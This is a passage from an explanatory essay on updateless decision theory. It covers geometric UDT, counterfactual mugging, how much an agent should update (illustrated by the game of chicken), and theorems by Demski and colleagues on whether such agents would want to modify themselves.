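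The same rule solves the problem of the odd world. If the ordinary worlds form one hypothesis and the blue-light world another, the fallback is to press on green. Not pressing would benefit the odd world but leave the ordinary ones worse off than the fallback, so the rule excludes it, and the agent presses however large R is.

But the result depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains nothing under tails, which is enough to rule it out. If they belong to a single hypothesis about a world with a fair coin and Omega in it, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. Geometric UDT therefore needs a principle for grouping possibilities into hypotheses, and that grouping determines where the agent behaves updatelessly.

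An earlier calculation in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* avoids the block by using a different fallback, in which both sides of the coin end up with nothing if they fail to agree. The agent starts with $500 and Omega visits five times. The agent pays twice and then refuses, because this leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, the largest product of the two sums. If the tails side could keep its $500 without an agreement, it would have no reason to agree to any payment.

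A commenter objected to the puppy example. If both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, it doesn't matter which world is real, and the AI should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski replied that the weights describe uncertainty about people's true values, and that his method is better by those values, whatever they are. That claim is true when his method is compared with the fallback, at least where some deal improves on the fallback, but false when it is compared with always making rainbows, because people who value rainbows would get 200 from that policy and only 100 from Demski's. His method protects people from having their true values ignored, but it gives them a lower average.

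The method also fails if the utilities under two hypotheses are exactly opposed. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of gains can never rise above zero, and the method can't choose between the fallback and policies that would be better under all the other hypotheses. Demski acknowledges this and notes that a very broad set of hypotheses could contain an opposite for each of its members.

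### How much to update

An agent could condition on some facts and remain updateless about others. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argues that every such choice involves the same trade-off. When an agent conditions on a fact, it can use that fact wherever it is helpful, but it stops cooperating with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

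One of his examples is the trillionth digit of π. Learning the digit might help an agent in ways it can't foresee, but an agent that lets all its choices depend on the digit will refuse a mugging based on it. If the agent knew that the digit would be useful only in a certain quiz show, it could resolve to use it only there, but it usually doesn't know in advance where the digit will be useful.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid choosing between conditioning and following its prior by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already conditioned on them; otherwise, it is still following its prior.

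The choice matters most when agents deal with each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gains 1 by going straight when the other swerves, loses 1 by swerving when the other goes straight, and loses 10 in a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other goes straight, and an opponent who knows this will go straight. A driver who commits to going straight before learning anything might frighten the opponent into swerving.

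If the driver's prior gives a probability p to the opponent's swerving, committing early is worth p − 10(1 − p) and waiting is worth −1. Committing is therefore better when p is above 9/11, or about 0.82. A driver who starts with p = 0.8 should wait and respond to what it sees, while one who starts with p = 0.9 should commit and ignore anything it might learn. If two drivers start with p = 0.9, both commit and they crash. Each has chosen correctly by its own prior, and no rule independent of the priors could have determined how much they should update.

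Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, they learn like anyone else and respond to each fact as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but complained that the agent must decide how to respond to a fact while it still holds its early beliefs, which may be poor. Agents with different early beliefs may also adopt plans that clash.

A commenter suggested that agents should always condition on the results of their calculations but never on their observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. A reviewer of Demski's essay similarly recommended keeping the prior for physics and learning freely about logic. Soto answered that the boundary between logical and physical facts may not be sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The proposal also gives up the gains from logical updatelessness, which its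 supporter accepted because he thought muggings based on mathematical facts would be rare.

How much an agent should update also depends on how others predict it. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, shows this with a mugging in which the coin may be biased. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches Omega toss the coin a few times before the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may give the agent $100, depending on what Omega predicts.

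In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After ten practice heads in a row the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, and pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should pay whatever it has seen, because the coin is fair on average. An agent using UDT1.1 chooses the right policy in both versions if its prior describes Omega correctly. It treats the practice tosses as evidence only if Omega does.

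### When an agent endorses its later choices

The usual defence of UDT is that an updating agent would want to rewrite itself. For example, it would pay for a device that makes it honour its agreement with Omega. This defence is incomplete unless a UDT agent would not want to rewrite itself. In his 2024 essay, Demski remarked that he knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust* gives some, which it describes as sketches. It says that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor.

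A policy in UDT1.1 may include acts that alter the agent's later responses. For any such policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The environment is assumed to be fair, which means that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Then π has the same expected utility as eff(π), so the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

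The authors find this unsatisfying. UDT1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Realistic agents must do new thinking when they reach a situation, and they can't predict the result beforehand. UDT1, which chooses one output at a time, is a better model of this. Their most detailed theorem shows that UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act either, if five assumptions hold:

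- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other input, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as giving that response freely.
- If the agent leaves a later choice to its own search for the best pair of responses, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name now.
- The agent is certain that the best response to the later input, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
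- The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT1 rule, though it needn't know what the rule will recommend.

The fourth assumption excludes coordination failures like the one between the two copies that had to return different letters. The third is the most demanding. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The assumption that forced and free responses are worth the same can also be challenged. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that an agent's present and later choices might be correlated with different things. Someone who programs an AI to take a certain act probably reasons like other people, while the AI that takes the act a thousand years later may reason more like other advanced AIs. The programmer might therefore want to fix the AI's choice now. Demski replied that any theorem of this kind needs assumptions, and that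 an assumption ruling out such differences was in the spirit of UDT. The commenter agreed that it would be enough, but considered it a large assumption to make in practice.

None of these theorems requires the agent to have a good prior. The agent that leaves the button alone because of a stranger with a blue light satisfies the fairness assumption, so under UDT1.1 it doesn't want to change itself. Self-endorsement therefore answers the objection that a UDT agent would abandon UDT, but not the objection that it fails to learn.

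Two later works relax some of the assumptions. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, his 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than treating self-modification as a separate class of acts whose effects are certain. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website, replaces the third assumption with a weaker one. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, a self-modifying act can look better by at most ε. According to the manuscript, this error averages out to zero over time in a suitable learning agent. That would be useful if the proofs hold up, but an average of zero still allows occasional large errors, and one might be enough to make an agent rewrite itself permanently.

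*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a learning agent that combines UDT1.1's choice of a whole policy with ordinary updating. The agent has beliefs about which universe it inhabits, with itself as part of that universe. After each action and each observation, it updates these beliefs and uses them to calculate the best policy. Such an agent can learn from a broad prior and would soon disregard the stranger with the blue light. It would also refuse to pay Omega once it was certain of tails, because it gives no weight to a world it has already ruled out, even when choosing a whole policy.

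According to MATS's mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski now gives less priority to combining UDT with learning and studies when one updating reasoner should trust another.
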